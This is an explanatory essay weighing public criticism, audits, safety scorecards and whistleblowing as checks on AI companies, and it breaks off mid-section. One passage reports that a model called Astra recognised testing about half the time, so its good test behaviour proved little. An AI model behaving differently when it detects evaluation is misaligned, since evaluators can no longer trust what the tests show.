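# Public criticism of AI companies as a check on their conduct: the case for and against

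## What public-interest criticism is, and the arguments for and against it

A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Their managers decide what to train, which dangers to test for, when a model is safe enough to release and how much to tell the public. Outsiders see the finished product and whatever documents the company chooses to publish. Employees, former employees, researchers, journalists and nonprofit organisations have tried to narrow this gap in knowledge by criticising the companies publicly. Public-interest criticism is published criticism of a company's conduct on the ground that the conduct affects the public. It does not include a customer's complaint about a bill or a rival's advertisement.

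Supporters say public-interest criticism holds AI companies to account. Opponents say it spreads alarm, gives away secrets and unfairly harms reputations. Judging between them requires a stricter definition of accountability than the everyday one.

### How much accountability criticism can supply

Discussions of accountability usually start from the definition Mark Bovens gave in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). He treats it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, meaning whoever receives the account, such as a court, a parliament, an auditor or even a journalist. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Without the possibility of consequences, Bovens says, the actor is only volunteering information.

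This definition of accountability is narrower than ordinary usage. In a companion article, *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens distinguishes accountability as a virtue, a quality people praise in an organisation, from accountability as a mechanism through which somebody can call the organisation to answer. A company may have the virtue, at least in its own estimation, without being subject to the mechanism. Publishing documents is not enough to create the mechanism, because publication does not guarantee that any particular body will examine them.

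Public criticism fits part of the scheme. It can inform people who would otherwise not know what to ask. It can also damage reputations, and Bovens counts bad publicity as a real, though informal, consequence. His example is Edith Cresson, a European commissioner whose public image and career fell apart under the publicity that followed allegations of nepotism.

Criticism does not oblige a company to respond. A company can ignore a reporter's question but not a court's, and no critic can issue a binding order to stop a training run or withdraw a model. Bovens had a similar doubt about interest groups and charities that scrutinise public agencies, since they often cannot impose sanctions. The doubt is stronger for companies, because he was writing about public bodies, which owe citizens an account of their conduct because of their public role. Critics of private AI developers are arguing,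 among other things, that these companies owe the public one too.

So criticism mostly has to work through others who have the power to act. Bovens describes ombudsmen who expose mismanagement but cannot enforce a remedy, and who depend on parliament to press the minister. Christopher Wylie's case was similar. He had worked at the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, and he risked liability under his confidentiality agreements to describe how it harvested some 50 million Facebook profiles. Sonia Katyal, in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, credits him with setting off a string of federal inquiries.

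Passing on information can also fail to change a company's conduct. In 2024 a Microsoft engineer told the company's board and the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, that an image generator was producing violent content alongside images of children. Microsoft allegedly went on marketing the product without significant changes (Cortese, Hong and Lin, 2025, *Stopping AI Harm Starts with Protecting Whistleblowers*). Both bodies had real power over the company, but little seems to have followed.

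### Insiders, outsiders, and the choice between leaving and speaking

Insiders are current or former staff and contractors. A whistleblower is an insider who reports wrongdoing or danger to someone who can act on it, inside or outside the company. Outsiders such as academics, journalists and nonprofits have no such tie to the company. Academics can test a public product, journalists can cultivate sources, and nonprofits can pay people to read company documents closely, but none of them attend the company's internal meetings. Insiders can also help with what Bovens calls the problem of many hands, which is that so many people are involved in a decision in a large organisation that an outsider struggles to establish who was responsible for it.

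*Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, is the classic account of the choice insiders face when their organisation gets worse. They can leave, which Hirschman called exit, or stay and try to repair it by complaining, which he called voice. Loyal members will usually complain for longer before giving up.

Many AI employees have used voice without exit, speaking out without resigning. Clubic's *Comment les chercheurs de Google se battent pour révéler au monde* reports that in March 2026 nearly 1,000 staff of Google and OpenAI signed a joint letter against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. In July, more than 1,200 people at OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic called for a collective slowdown in AI development. Others have left and said why. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Robert O'Callahan, who resigned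 from Google because his team was designing chips to make AI faster and cheaper and he thought AI was already progressing too quickly. Because he explained his reasons publicly, his resignation was voice as well as exit, and the public could learn from it.

Hirschman also saw that exit can weaken voice, because the members who care most about quality tend to leave first. This may be a serious problem in AI. Mowshowitz notes that interviews on the extinction risk from AI tend to come from former employees, which he attributes to pressure, mostly cultural, on current employees to stay quiet. If he is right, many staff can speak publicly only after they resign, when they can no longer criticize the company from inside.

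### The case for

Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, recently made a forceful case for criticism. The nonprofit published his essay on 3 November under a title suggesting that making trouble for AI companies had become a proper job (80,000 Hours, 2026). Wiblin wants more staff who object loudly and sometimes quit, more investigative reporting, more experts who explain exactly what a company did wrong, and more advocates who publicize it. Three recent episodes prompted him: a draft federal bill that Anthropic had circulated, OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, and Google DeepMind contracts that restrict criticism.

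Put together with what other writers on his side say, the argument runs like this:

1. AI companies know far more about their systems and conduct than the public does.
2. They largely grade their own safety.
3. Law moves slowly compared with the technology.
4. Companies depend on staff, customers and legislators, and these people respond to criticism.

Therefore public criticism can change a company's conduct when little else will do so in time, and more people should engage in it.

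All four premises are empirical, and the evidence for them varies a good deal in quality.

The gap in knowledge is the least controversial. Katyal, a law professor at Berkeley, writes that the industries that design AI know more about it than everyone else, and that companies' property rights in their algorithms make the algorithms hard to scrutinise, sometimes even for defendants whom software has helped to convict. Cortese and colleagues cite a 2007 report by the National Whistleblower Center, according to which whistleblowers detected 43% of fraud cases in private corporations and professional auditors detected 19%. The center is an advocacy group, and its figures concern fraud, which has a legal definition. Whether a model is too dangerous to release is often a matter of judgement, so the figures probably overstate the advantage of insiders at AI companies.

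Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, illustrates self-grading with Astra, the model that OpenAI began to release in September 2026. Testers found that around half the time the model could recognise that it was being tested, so its good behaviour proved little. They told OpenAI that they could not say whether it was safe, and OpenAI released it. Someone outside the release team evidently did examine the model, but the company made the final decision. Rodriguez also reports that OpenAI had paused its biggest training run for a few weeks, at real expense, to tighten security and run more tests, so self-grading does sometimes lead a company to hold back. She worries that every week a company holds back, it loses customers, investors and researchers to rivals.

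The claim that law is slow is true of the US Congress. After the November 2026 elections, Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats and at least 250 House seats, according to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. An ordinary bill needs 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster. President Trump opposes binding AI rules, and overriding a presidential veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Yet Wiblin expects narrower measures to attract large majorities from both parties, and California, Illinois and New York have already passed AI laws.

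The argument depends most on the fourth premise. Wiblin gives two reasons why companies respond: many people who work there want to do the right thing, and managers fear that staff will decide they are working for the "bad guys", which would make it harder to keep and hire talent. In the best-known precedent, staff pressure changed a company's decision, but the change did not last. Google gave up a Pentagon contract in 2018 after its employees petitioned against it. It has since lifted its restrictions on military AI, as Clubic recounts, and signed an agreement that allows the Pentagon to use its AI for any lawful government purpose.

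Public criticism clearly gets legislators' attention. Mowshowitz relays an account by Nate Soares, a campaigner on AI risk who used to struggle to get meetings with lawmakers. After a much-publicised resignation from Anthropic in September 2026, about six members of Congress came through a single meeting in Washington, asking basic questions. That attention may not lead to votes, though, and a pollster whom Mowshowitz quotes ranked AI only 22nd of 39 issues in importance to voters. The case that criticism influences customers is the weakest. Nearly eight in ten Americans tell pollsters they favour slowing or stopping AI development, but an opinion about an industry is a poor guide to whether someone cancels a subscription.

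Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion depends on further assumptions. One is the moral assumption that people affected by a technology have some claim to an explanation of a private firm's lawful decisions. Case studies cannot settle that, but they can help test another assumption, that pressure makes companies behave better and not merely look better. Wiblin calls the record of such pressure remarkable given the modest effort behind it.

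Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, seems less sure. In an interview with him, Wiblin suggested that Shah was unenthusiastic about firm safety commitments that companies make in response to public or political pressure. Shah thinks company safety teams probably have the most influence on whether AI systems are safe at a technical level. If so, a critic who persuades members of those teams to resign could make the systems less safe.

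### The case against

David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, made the opposing case on the *All-In* podcast in September 2026. He was responding to Jacob Coxon, who had announced on X on 8 September that he had resigned from Anthropic, saying that it and OpenAI were gambling with human lives. Ciel Voilé's *Coxon, lanceur d'alerte de l'IA ?* (2026) includes a French translation of remarks that match Sacks's. Amuse on X's *Follow the Power*, published in a partisan American newsletter, defends and extends them.

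The argument is that a whistleblower must have something to reveal, and Coxon produced no document, dataset or hidden incident. When *WIRED* asked him whether Anthropic was cutting corners, he answered, "No, not yet." He had made a forecast, which Amuse on X says can be honest and still be an opinion.

*The Wall Street Journal* published its story about 18 minutes before Coxon's thread appeared. Within 15 minutes of the thread, three people had reposted it with comments. These first three all worked for groups that campaign on AI policy or warn of AI catastrophe. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker associated with the investor Jaan Tallinn, recommended $516,000 for one of those groups in 2025 and more than $2 million for another. Tallinn also led an early investment round in Anthropic. Amuse on X concludes that citizens should ask how independent these groups are before asking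 about their view of the future.

The point about missing information is the strongest of these, and it holds on Bovens's own terms, because a critic who brings a forum nothing new gives it nothing to question the company about. A forecast from someone with inside access is a kind of evidence, but nobody outside can check it. The material on timing and money shows that the reaction was less spontaneous than it looked. It has no bearing on whether Coxon was right, and Amuse on X grants that no document shows Tallinn directing anyone's post.

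It is fairer to question Coxon's candour. Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'* summarises a Pirate Wires investigation, which found that a communications firm had sought an interview for him, although he had denied on Fox News that he had worked with third parties. The investigation did not dispute his claims about risk. The industry's side has also had undisclosed help. Lorenz and Johnston, in *A Pro-AI Super PAC’s Secret Meme Sockpuppets*, linked accounts that mocked the industry's opponents to a political fund with ties to OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz.

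Sacks's complaint covers only some of the costs that opponents attribute to public criticism. The full list is longer:

- A false or unfair accusation can do lasting harm to a company's reputation, since corrections seldom reach everyone who read the charge. The company may also be unable to answer fully without exposing employees or customers.
- An insider may reveal trade secrets, meaning information that has commercial value because its owner keeps it secret. No court can make a published secret secret again.
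- Details about weak defences help attackers as well as regulators. Wiblin himself thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is stealing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, from American companies.
- Critics have motives and funders of their own. An employee does not become an impartial judge by attacking an employer, as Spider's Web's *Google rozwija potężną AI. Pracownicy żądają prawa do ostrzegania* (2026) points out, and may misjudge a risk, lack context or simply dislike a lawful business decision.
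- Alarmism can push legislators into bad law. If the predicted disaster does not arrive, it can also teach the public to ignore the next warning.
- Staff who expect a colleague to leak their memos will write fewer candid ones. Managers then lose warnings that they might have acted on.
- Criticism may fall hardest on the companies that disclose most. Rodriguez can fault OpenAI for a 2025 rule that lets it relax its safety requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them, because OpenAI published the rule. A developer that publishes nothing gives its critics nothing to quote.

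Each objection applies to some critics more than others. Trade secrets and candid memos are at risk mainly from insiders, while a researcher who tests a product anyone can buy reveals neither. Outsiders impose most of the penalty on disclosure because they work from whatever companies publish. The fear about memos is a prediction about how people behave at work, and only evidence from inside the companies could confirm it.

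### Confidentiality, disparagement and protected disclosure

Companies guard against some of these losses by contract, and press reports often confuse the different terms. Suppose an engineer learns that her employer skipped a safety test before releasing a model. A non-disclosure agreement, which is a contract not to reveal confidential information, would forbid her to publish the test records. She could still call the company reckless, as long as she revealed nothing confidential. A non-disparagement clause would forbid that remark, even if she based it entirely on a newspaper article. Trade-secret law may also bind her, whatever she has signed.

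A protected disclosure is a report that the law shields from retaliation, such as dismissal, a lawsuit or loss of pay, because of what the report contains and who receives it. Statutes differ from place to place. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* explains that in Britain, section 43J of the Employment Rights Act 1996 voids any contract term to the extent that it would prevent such a disclosure. The worker must have information that she reasonably believes to be in the public interest and that tends to show a crime, a breach of the law, a danger to health and safety or a similar failure. The engineer with evidence of a skipped test could well qualify.

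Much public-interest criticism would fall outside whistleblowing law. Coxon's forecast fits the law's wording poorly, and so would an objection to a lawful military contract. A non-disparagement clause can therefore silence someone whom the law does not protect. Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist who left Google DeepMind in October 2026, wrote that the clause he had signed "forbids any criticism forever". Google has said that it will not enforce such terms against people who leave and that it has always encouraged open dialogue about safety, according to NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks*. One employee replied that a clause nobody can enforce still intimidates people.

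### Four questions for any case

General arguments can go no further without particular episodes, and four questions make one episode comparable with another.

1. What did the critics know? They may have had documents, first-hand observation or test results that others could repeat, or they may have had an inference or a forecast.
2. What did the company say it lost? A company may claim harm to its reputation, its secrets, its security or trust among its staff, and some such claims come with evidence while others do not.
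3. What changed afterwards? A rewritten contract, a withdrawn product or a new law counts for more than a statement of regret, and a change that the company had already planned counts for little.
4. Would another mechanism have done as well? The candidates include a regulator, a court, an internal reporting channel and an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with continuing access to a developer's staff, systems and records.

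## Publishing results by company name: face recognition audits and safety scorecards

Critics who can buy a company's product can test it without leaks from insiders, publish the results with the company named, and repeat the test later to see whether the product improved. Researchers did this with face-analysis software in 2017 and 2018. Other groups now publish grades for AI developers, hoping for a similar effect, but they have much less to measure.

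### Gender Shades

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested software from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a product of the Chinese company Megvii. The software guessed from a photograph of a face whether the person was a man or a woman. This is a different task from face recognition, which means trying to work out whose face it is, and Amazon later emphasised the difference. Buolamwini worked at the MIT Media Lab and Gebru at Microsoft Research, so Gebru was criticising her own employer. The error rates they reported are out of date, because the companies have long since replaced the software.

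Developers usually judged such software on standard sets of photographs. Buolamwini and Gebru found that lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one set, IJB-A, and 86.2% of another, Adience. The overall error rate on such a set can be low even when the software often fails on darker faces. Software that made no errors on lighter faces and got a quarter of the darker ones wrong would have an error rate of only about 3.5% on Adience.

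The researchers built their own test set, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, from 1,270 photographs of members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Finland, Iceland and Sweden. Parliamentarians were a good choice because their official portraits are public and mostly well lit, so poor photography was unlikely to explain errors. A dermatologist determined each person's skin type on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, and the researchers counted the three darkest types as darker-skinned. Women and darker-skinned people each made up a little under half of the set.

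All three products made more errors on women than on men, and more on darker faces than on lighter ones. Error rates were by far the highest for darker-skinned women. IBM's software got 34.7% of them wrong, compared with 0.3% of lighter-skinned men and the 50% expected from random guessing.

### The retest

For *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini ran the same photographs through the three companies' software again in August 2018. They also tested two companies that *Gender Shades* had not named, Amazon and the smaller firm Kairos. Their results for darker-skinned women are shown below, alongside the earlier ones.

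| Company | Named in *Gender Shades*? | Error on darker-skinned women, first audit | Error on darker-skinned women, retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | No | not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | not tested | 22.5% |

Raji and Buolamwini report that all the named companies released new versions within seven months of the audit, and that their overall error rates fell by between 5.72 and 8.3 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the audit had not covered, had overall error rates of 8.66% and 6.60%.

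IBM improved least. It had announced an error rate of about 3.5% for darker-skinned women with its new version, measured on its own, similar set of photographs. The outside retest found 17%. The two tests were not identical, but a customer who had seen only IBM's figure would have thought the problem nearly solved.

The comparison suggests that naming companies worked. Amazon and Kairos sold the same kind of software in the same years, but their error rates in 2018 were still similar to those of the named companies before the audit. If better training methods had been spreading through the industry, Amazon's and Kairos's error rates should have fallen too.

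This evidence falls well short of an experiment, though. Nobody chose at random which companies to name, and there were only five companies. Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so their error rates may have been even higher then. Some of the named companies may already have been working on new versions. They also knew which photographs the critics were using and could have tuned their software to them, in which case the retest overstates their improvement. Even so, all three named companies corrected the specific failing the audit had publicised within months, which is hard to put down to coincidence. Raji and Buolamwini (2023), in *Actionable Auditing Revisited*, were more cautious about audits in general, writing that "we struggle to understand the real-world impact of these audits".

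### Amazon's objections

Amazon disputed the result in January 2019. Matt Wood, who ran artificial intelligence at its cloud division, argued on the company's blog that guessing a person's sex and matching a face to an identity are separate functions, so errors in one don't show how accurate the other is. He also said that the researchers had used an outdated version of the product, Rekognition, and had ignored the 99% confidence setting that Amazon recommended for police work. Amazon had run its own check with similar parliamentary photographs and a million other faces, and found no false matches.

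Buolamwini replied that a company selling one face product with a proven bias should doubt that its others are unbiased. That spring dozens of AI researchers, including the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, published a letter defending the study. They pointed out that no law required police to use Amazon's recommended setting.

Amazon was right that the study did not measure face matching, but its own check measured only matching and so did not address the 31.4% error rate. Amazon was also right that the tested version was out of date by January 2019. However, Raji and Buolamwini had tested every company's software as customers could buy it in August 2018, and Amazon's update came out that November. In December 2019, NIST, the US government's measurement laboratory, found that many matching algorithms made far more false matches on Black and Asian faces than on white ones. Amazon had not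 submitted its algorithm for the test.

In one week of June 2020, IBM gave up general-purpose face recognition, Amazon suspended police use of Rekognition for a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police until a federal law governed it. Amazon later extended its suspension indefinitely. In 2022 Microsoft began withdrawing the feature that guessed a person's gender, which *Gender Shades* had tested. The audits gave campaigners their best figures, but the June announcements came during mass protests over the police killing of George Floyd, and we cannot know what the companies would have done without the protests.

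### The AI Safety Index

Graders have to judge whether a company manages dangerous AI well, largely from documents the company wrote, because a test on 1,270 photographs cannot settle it.

The best-known attempt is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, and it has published four editions since late 2024. For the July 2026 edition its staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, and sent each company a 35-question survey. They sorted the evidence under 37 indicators in six domains:

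- risk assessment, such as tests for dangerous capabilities
- current harms
- safety frameworks, which are a developer's published statements of which model capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do when they appear
- existential safety, meaning plans for controlling future systems that match or exceed human abilities
- governance and accountability
- information sharing

Seven outside experts then gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew about. The institute averaged the grades within each domain, then averaged the domain grades to get an overall grade. It set no fixed weights for the indicators. It also keeps each expert's grades confidential, so readers cannot tell how much the experts disagreed.

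Two awkward indicators record whether a company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. A company that considers such a ban a mistake can therefore lose credit over a policy disagreement. The panel also includes campaigners, such as Sneha Revanur of the advocacy group Encode, alongside academics like Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley.

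| Company | 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C- | C | C |
| Meta | F | D | D | D+ |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D | F | D | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | D- | D- |
| xAI | D- | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | – | F | D | F |
| Mistral | – | – | – | F |

Small changes in this table mean little, because the indicators and the panel have changed between editions and a grade can depend on a few hundredths of a point. OpenAI's 2.28 in July 2026 was 0.02 short of a C+. Larger changes may reflect what the institute chose to count. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh in the edition that added indicators for serious incidents and military use, and the reviewers cited reports that its chatbot, Grok, had generated sexual images of minors.

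The Future of Life Institute's two-page summary says the index is meant to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards". The institute's president, the physicist Max Tegmark, put it more gently when the first edition came out. *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, a post on an online forum, quotes him telling *IEEE Spectrum* that "the purpose of this is not to shame anybody".

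There are some signs that the pressure has changed what companies do. Five companies answered the survey for the December 2025 edition. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), the institute's announcement, called this a win for transparency. Five answered again in 2026, although xAI did not reply, for the first time since the index began. Meta rose from last place in 2024 to fourth, partly because it published a more detailed safety framework. In July 2025 OpenAI was the only company to have published its full whistleblowing policy, and Anthropic has since published one too.

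The institute itself offers another explanation for the frameworks, noting that five companies published or updated theirs as legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union approached. A company legally required to publish something would probably have done so whatever its grade.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped the commitment that matters most to the graders, a pledge to pause on their own if their models approach certain danger thresholds. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement for it. All four companies had been receiving grades since 2024, but they feared damage to their reputations less than stopping while a rival carried on.

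### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The other long-running scorecard measures something narrower. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, ask only what a company has told the public about its flagship foundation model, which is a large general-purpose model that others can build products on. The team, led from Stanford and other American universities, scores each company on 100 yes-or-no indicators:

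- 34 "upstream" indicators cover what goes into a model, such as training data, labour, computing power and energy.
- 30 cover the model itself, including its capabilities, its risks and how the company tested for them.
- 36 "downstream" indicators cover use. They include usage statistics, incident reports and whether the company has a stated policy on suing outsiders who test its models in good faith.

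Two team members score every indicator separately, and in 2025 they agreed 89.4% of the time. Each company then sees its draft scores and can contest them or disclose more. That exchange raised the average 2025 score by nearly ten points.

The average was 37 out of 100 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025. Six companies appear in all three editions.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
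| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |

Part of the 2024 rise came from new disclosures. Instead of relying on what was already public, the team had asked companies to write their own reports, and companies released new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. Several revealed for the first time how much computation they had used to train their models. These disclosures are about as close as a scorecard comes to showing a direct effect, because the companies made them in reports the graders had requested.

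The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret because the team rewrote the test and graded some companies for the first time. Of the 100 indicators, 55 were entirely new and only nine stayed the same. A lower average on a harder test does not show that companies became more secretive, but some clearly did. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its supplier of computing power in 2024 but named no supplier in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing how much text it trained on. Meta released no technical report for Llama 4, though it had for Llama 2. The number of companies willing to write a report fell from 14 to seven.

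IBM went from 64 to 95, the highest score in the index's history. But the three top scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. Wan and colleagues suggest that such customers want to know about training data and risks before they build on a model, because they take on some of the risk. IBM advertises its models to them as trustworthy, so its customers may have done more than the index's graders to make it open.

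### Whether grading penalises openness

The grades do not support the objection that criticism falls hardest on the companies that disclose most. The transparency index is designed so that a company that publishes nothing scores close to zero, and the companies that wrote their own reports in 2025 scored about twice as high as those that did not. On the safety index, the four companies without a published safety framework got a D- or an F in that domain. The Future of Life Institute concedes that it often cannot tell poor disclosure from poor practice, so a secretive company with excellent safeguards would get a bad grade.

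OpenAI was the only developer to tell the institute how its external testing related to its own staff's use of a model. It said that outsiders had finished testing only after a period of broad internal use. In its commentary, the institute listed this among the industry's failings and told OpenAI to assess the risks before such use. The other developers may well do the same or worse, but they received no such advice because they did not answer the question.

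Pause pledges produced a similar result. Four companies drew criticism in July 2026 for weakening theirs, while Mistral, which has no published framework, had no pledge to weaken or be accused of breaking. An executive who reads the headlines more closely than the grades could reasonably decide that publishing nothing draws less criticism. The drop in companies reporting to the transparency index is consistent with this, though the reasons they gave were more mundane. One said its team was too busy, and another said it was not an AI developer.

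In the institute's defence, it says it built its indicators around what outsiders can observe and left out subjects on which companies rarely disclose anything, such as spending on the security of model weights. It also offers companies the survey as a chance to fill gaps. Neither measure solves OpenAI's problem, because the damaging answer came from the survey. It would help if the institute gave visible credit for awkward admissions, because a company could then point to some benefit from making them.

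Companies also say that disclosure reveals their secrets. Anthropic gave the transparency team a stock reply for 27 indicators, saying that the information was proprietary. Google said that figures for the computation it used, combined with other facts, could help competitors and "bad actors" reconstruct its methods, and that details of its training data could help someone poison the data.

Wan and colleagues accept that there are real trade-offs in security, but they think companies can meet their indicator on preventing the theft of model weights with little or no loss. Eight of the 13 companies met it, including Google and Anthropic, which had cited security or secrecy elsewhere. This answers the security objection well for weights but less well for computing power. IBM disclosed its computation and costs, but for a model that cost about $10 million to build. Google would reveal much more,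 and because only a few companies compete at the frontier, its worry about rivals is plausible, even if its worry about criminals is a stretch.

### Satisfying the score without changing conduct

A company can also learn to please the graders. In 2025 the transparency team gave companies example answers for the first time, and almost all of IBM's disclosures copied their format. This wasn't dishonest, and the answers contained real figures, but it shows how much a score depends on the effort a company puts into the form. Earlier editions had also given points for useless disclosures, such as a statement that a language model could do "text generation".

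Wan and colleagues responded by tightening the criteria. A company now has to list the capabilities that it deliberately trained for, and it can claim that outsiders could reproduce its evaluations only if it publishes the code and prompts. These changes make it harder to earn points with empty answers, but they also make it hard to compare scores with the previous year's. No revision can make the index a measure of conduct, because it scores disclosure. For example, a company that discloses its carbon emissions gets the point whether they are high or low.

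The safety index tries to grade conduct, and whistleblowing is the best test of whether it can. The institute scores a company's whistleblowing policy separately from its treatment of people who speak up, so a well-written policy alone could not earn a good grade in that domain. Meta's policy was reasonable, but the reviewers marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and for other cases of suppressing dissent. They found a similar gap between policy and practice at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Alibaba.

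This works because former employees and journalists had already brought the cases to light. Where nobody has done so, the institute relies on the companies' own accounts and says it "must assume official reports are truthful", which it calls a significant limitation given the stakes. In most domains, a company that wrote a convincing document and ignored it would keep its grade until an insider spoke up. The institute proposes independent audits as a remedy, but its reviewers found that almost no company had obtained a truly independent review of its safety evaluations.

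Graders have made the least progress in getting companies to disclose their training data. On the five indicators about its size, make-up and availability, companies averaged 15% in 2025, and eight of the 13 scored zero. Wan and colleagues think copyright lawsuits discourage companies from saying more, and they expect this to change under the EU's AI Act, which requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. The team says its 2023 index contributed to the Act's transparency rules, and one of its leaders, Rishi Bommasani, helped write the code of practice that accompanies them.

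## Contracts that forbid criticism: OpenAI in 2024 and Google DeepMind in 2026

Graders can mark a company down for silencing its staff only once somebody has spoken up, and some companies have used contracts to discourage staff from doing so. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked people who resigned to promise never to disparage it, and warned that they could lose their equity if they refused. Google DeepMind put a lifetime ban on criticism into the contracts of some British staff, who began protesting against it in October 2026. Each company made concessions within ten days of the first press report, though OpenAI's went much further than Google's.

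### What OpenAI asked leavers to sign

OpenAI paid its employees partly in units, a kind of share in the company. The units vested in stages, meaning employees earned the right to keep more of them the longer they stayed. Technology workers generally regard vested equity as pay they have already received.

Under the exit papers that OpenAI (2024) gave one departing employee, a leaver had 60 days to sign a contract called a "General Release" in order to keep her vested units. By signing, she accepted these terms:

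- She gave up nearly all legal claims against OpenAI, including claims for retaliation and whistleblowing.
- She would make no "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory" statements calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation. This covered its officers, employees and shareholders too. The promise had no end date, and OpenAI made no matching promise about her.
- She would keep the terms secret "now and forever", except from her lawyer, her tax adviser, her accountant and her immediate family. If one of them told anybody else, she was liable.
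- If OpenAI proved a breach, it could take back her units and recover its legal costs. A private arbitrator would hear the dispute, so a court would probably never rule publicly on whether the contract was valid.

In return, she kept only the units that had already vested, so in effect she was agreeing to stay silent to keep pay she had already earned. Long-serving staff had usually vested the most units and probably knew the most, so the threat was also largest for the people whose criticism would have been most useful.

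Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in the spring of 2024, refused to sign a contract forbidding him to criticize the company. Quartz quotes him as saying he left because he was "losing confidence that it would behave responsibly" around the time of artificial general intelligence (AGI), the industry's term for a system that can do anything a person can. *The New York Times* put his vested equity at about $1.7 million, the vast majority of what he owned.

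### The reports of May 2024 and the reversal

*ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (Piper, 2024) revealed the agreement on the news site Vox on 17 May. According to a passage that the programmer Willison (2024) copied onto his blog that day, departing employees could not even acknowledge that it existed. The public therefore could not tell whether a former employee who said nothing had no complaints or had signed the agreement.

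Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised on X the next day. He wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. He also wrote that he had not known about the provision and should have. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that it dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

Vox then obtained hundreds of pages of internal documents. Altman had signed the April 2023 papers of the holding company that managed the equity, which gave the company wide powers to cancel vested units. Kwon had signed an exit letter containing the 60-day condition. Gizmodo took the documents to suggest that Altman had known all along. They show that he approved the power to cancel, but they do not prove that he had read the clause, since chief executives sign long contracts drafted by lawyers.

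The documents are more damaging on how the company treated people who hesitated to sign. In two cases it gave leavers only seven days. When one of them asked for more time, a representative warned that not signing "could impact your equity". After another leaver hired a lawyer, the company instead told him that people who did not sign could not take part in its share sales. OpenAI was not publicly traded, so without those sales he could not easily sell his units. Altman's assurance that OpenAI had never cancelled anyone's equity did not rule out this threat.

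On 23 May OpenAI told former employees in a memo that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed an exit agreement, according to a CNBC report carried by NBC Los Angeles. It also said it would not enforce the non-disparagement terms and would remove them from its standard exit papers. Kokotajlo kept his equity under these terms. The release excluded people whose agreements were mutual, meaning that OpenAI had also promised not to disparage them. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) accordingly described it as covering "a majority" of past employees. CNBC reported in June that OpenAI would also let current and former staff take part in share sales on equal terms.

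This is one of the clearest cases of criticism changing a company's conduct. The provision had lasted about five years, and OpenAI dropped it within six days of the first story. Kwon said his team had already noticed the problem, so OpenAI might have acted anyway. But in the month before the story it had not told former employees that they were free to speak, and Altman's first apology did not release them. OpenAI did so only after the second round of documents.

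### The Right to Warn letter and the complaint to the SEC

The May memo lifted the ban on disparagement but did not change the confidentiality terms. OpenAI's release had defined confidential information to include the company's "policies", "staffing", "practices" and "philosophies", and employees had signed a separate confidentiality agreement when they joined. A former employee could now call OpenAI reckless, but could not safely cite the internal policy that had convinced her.

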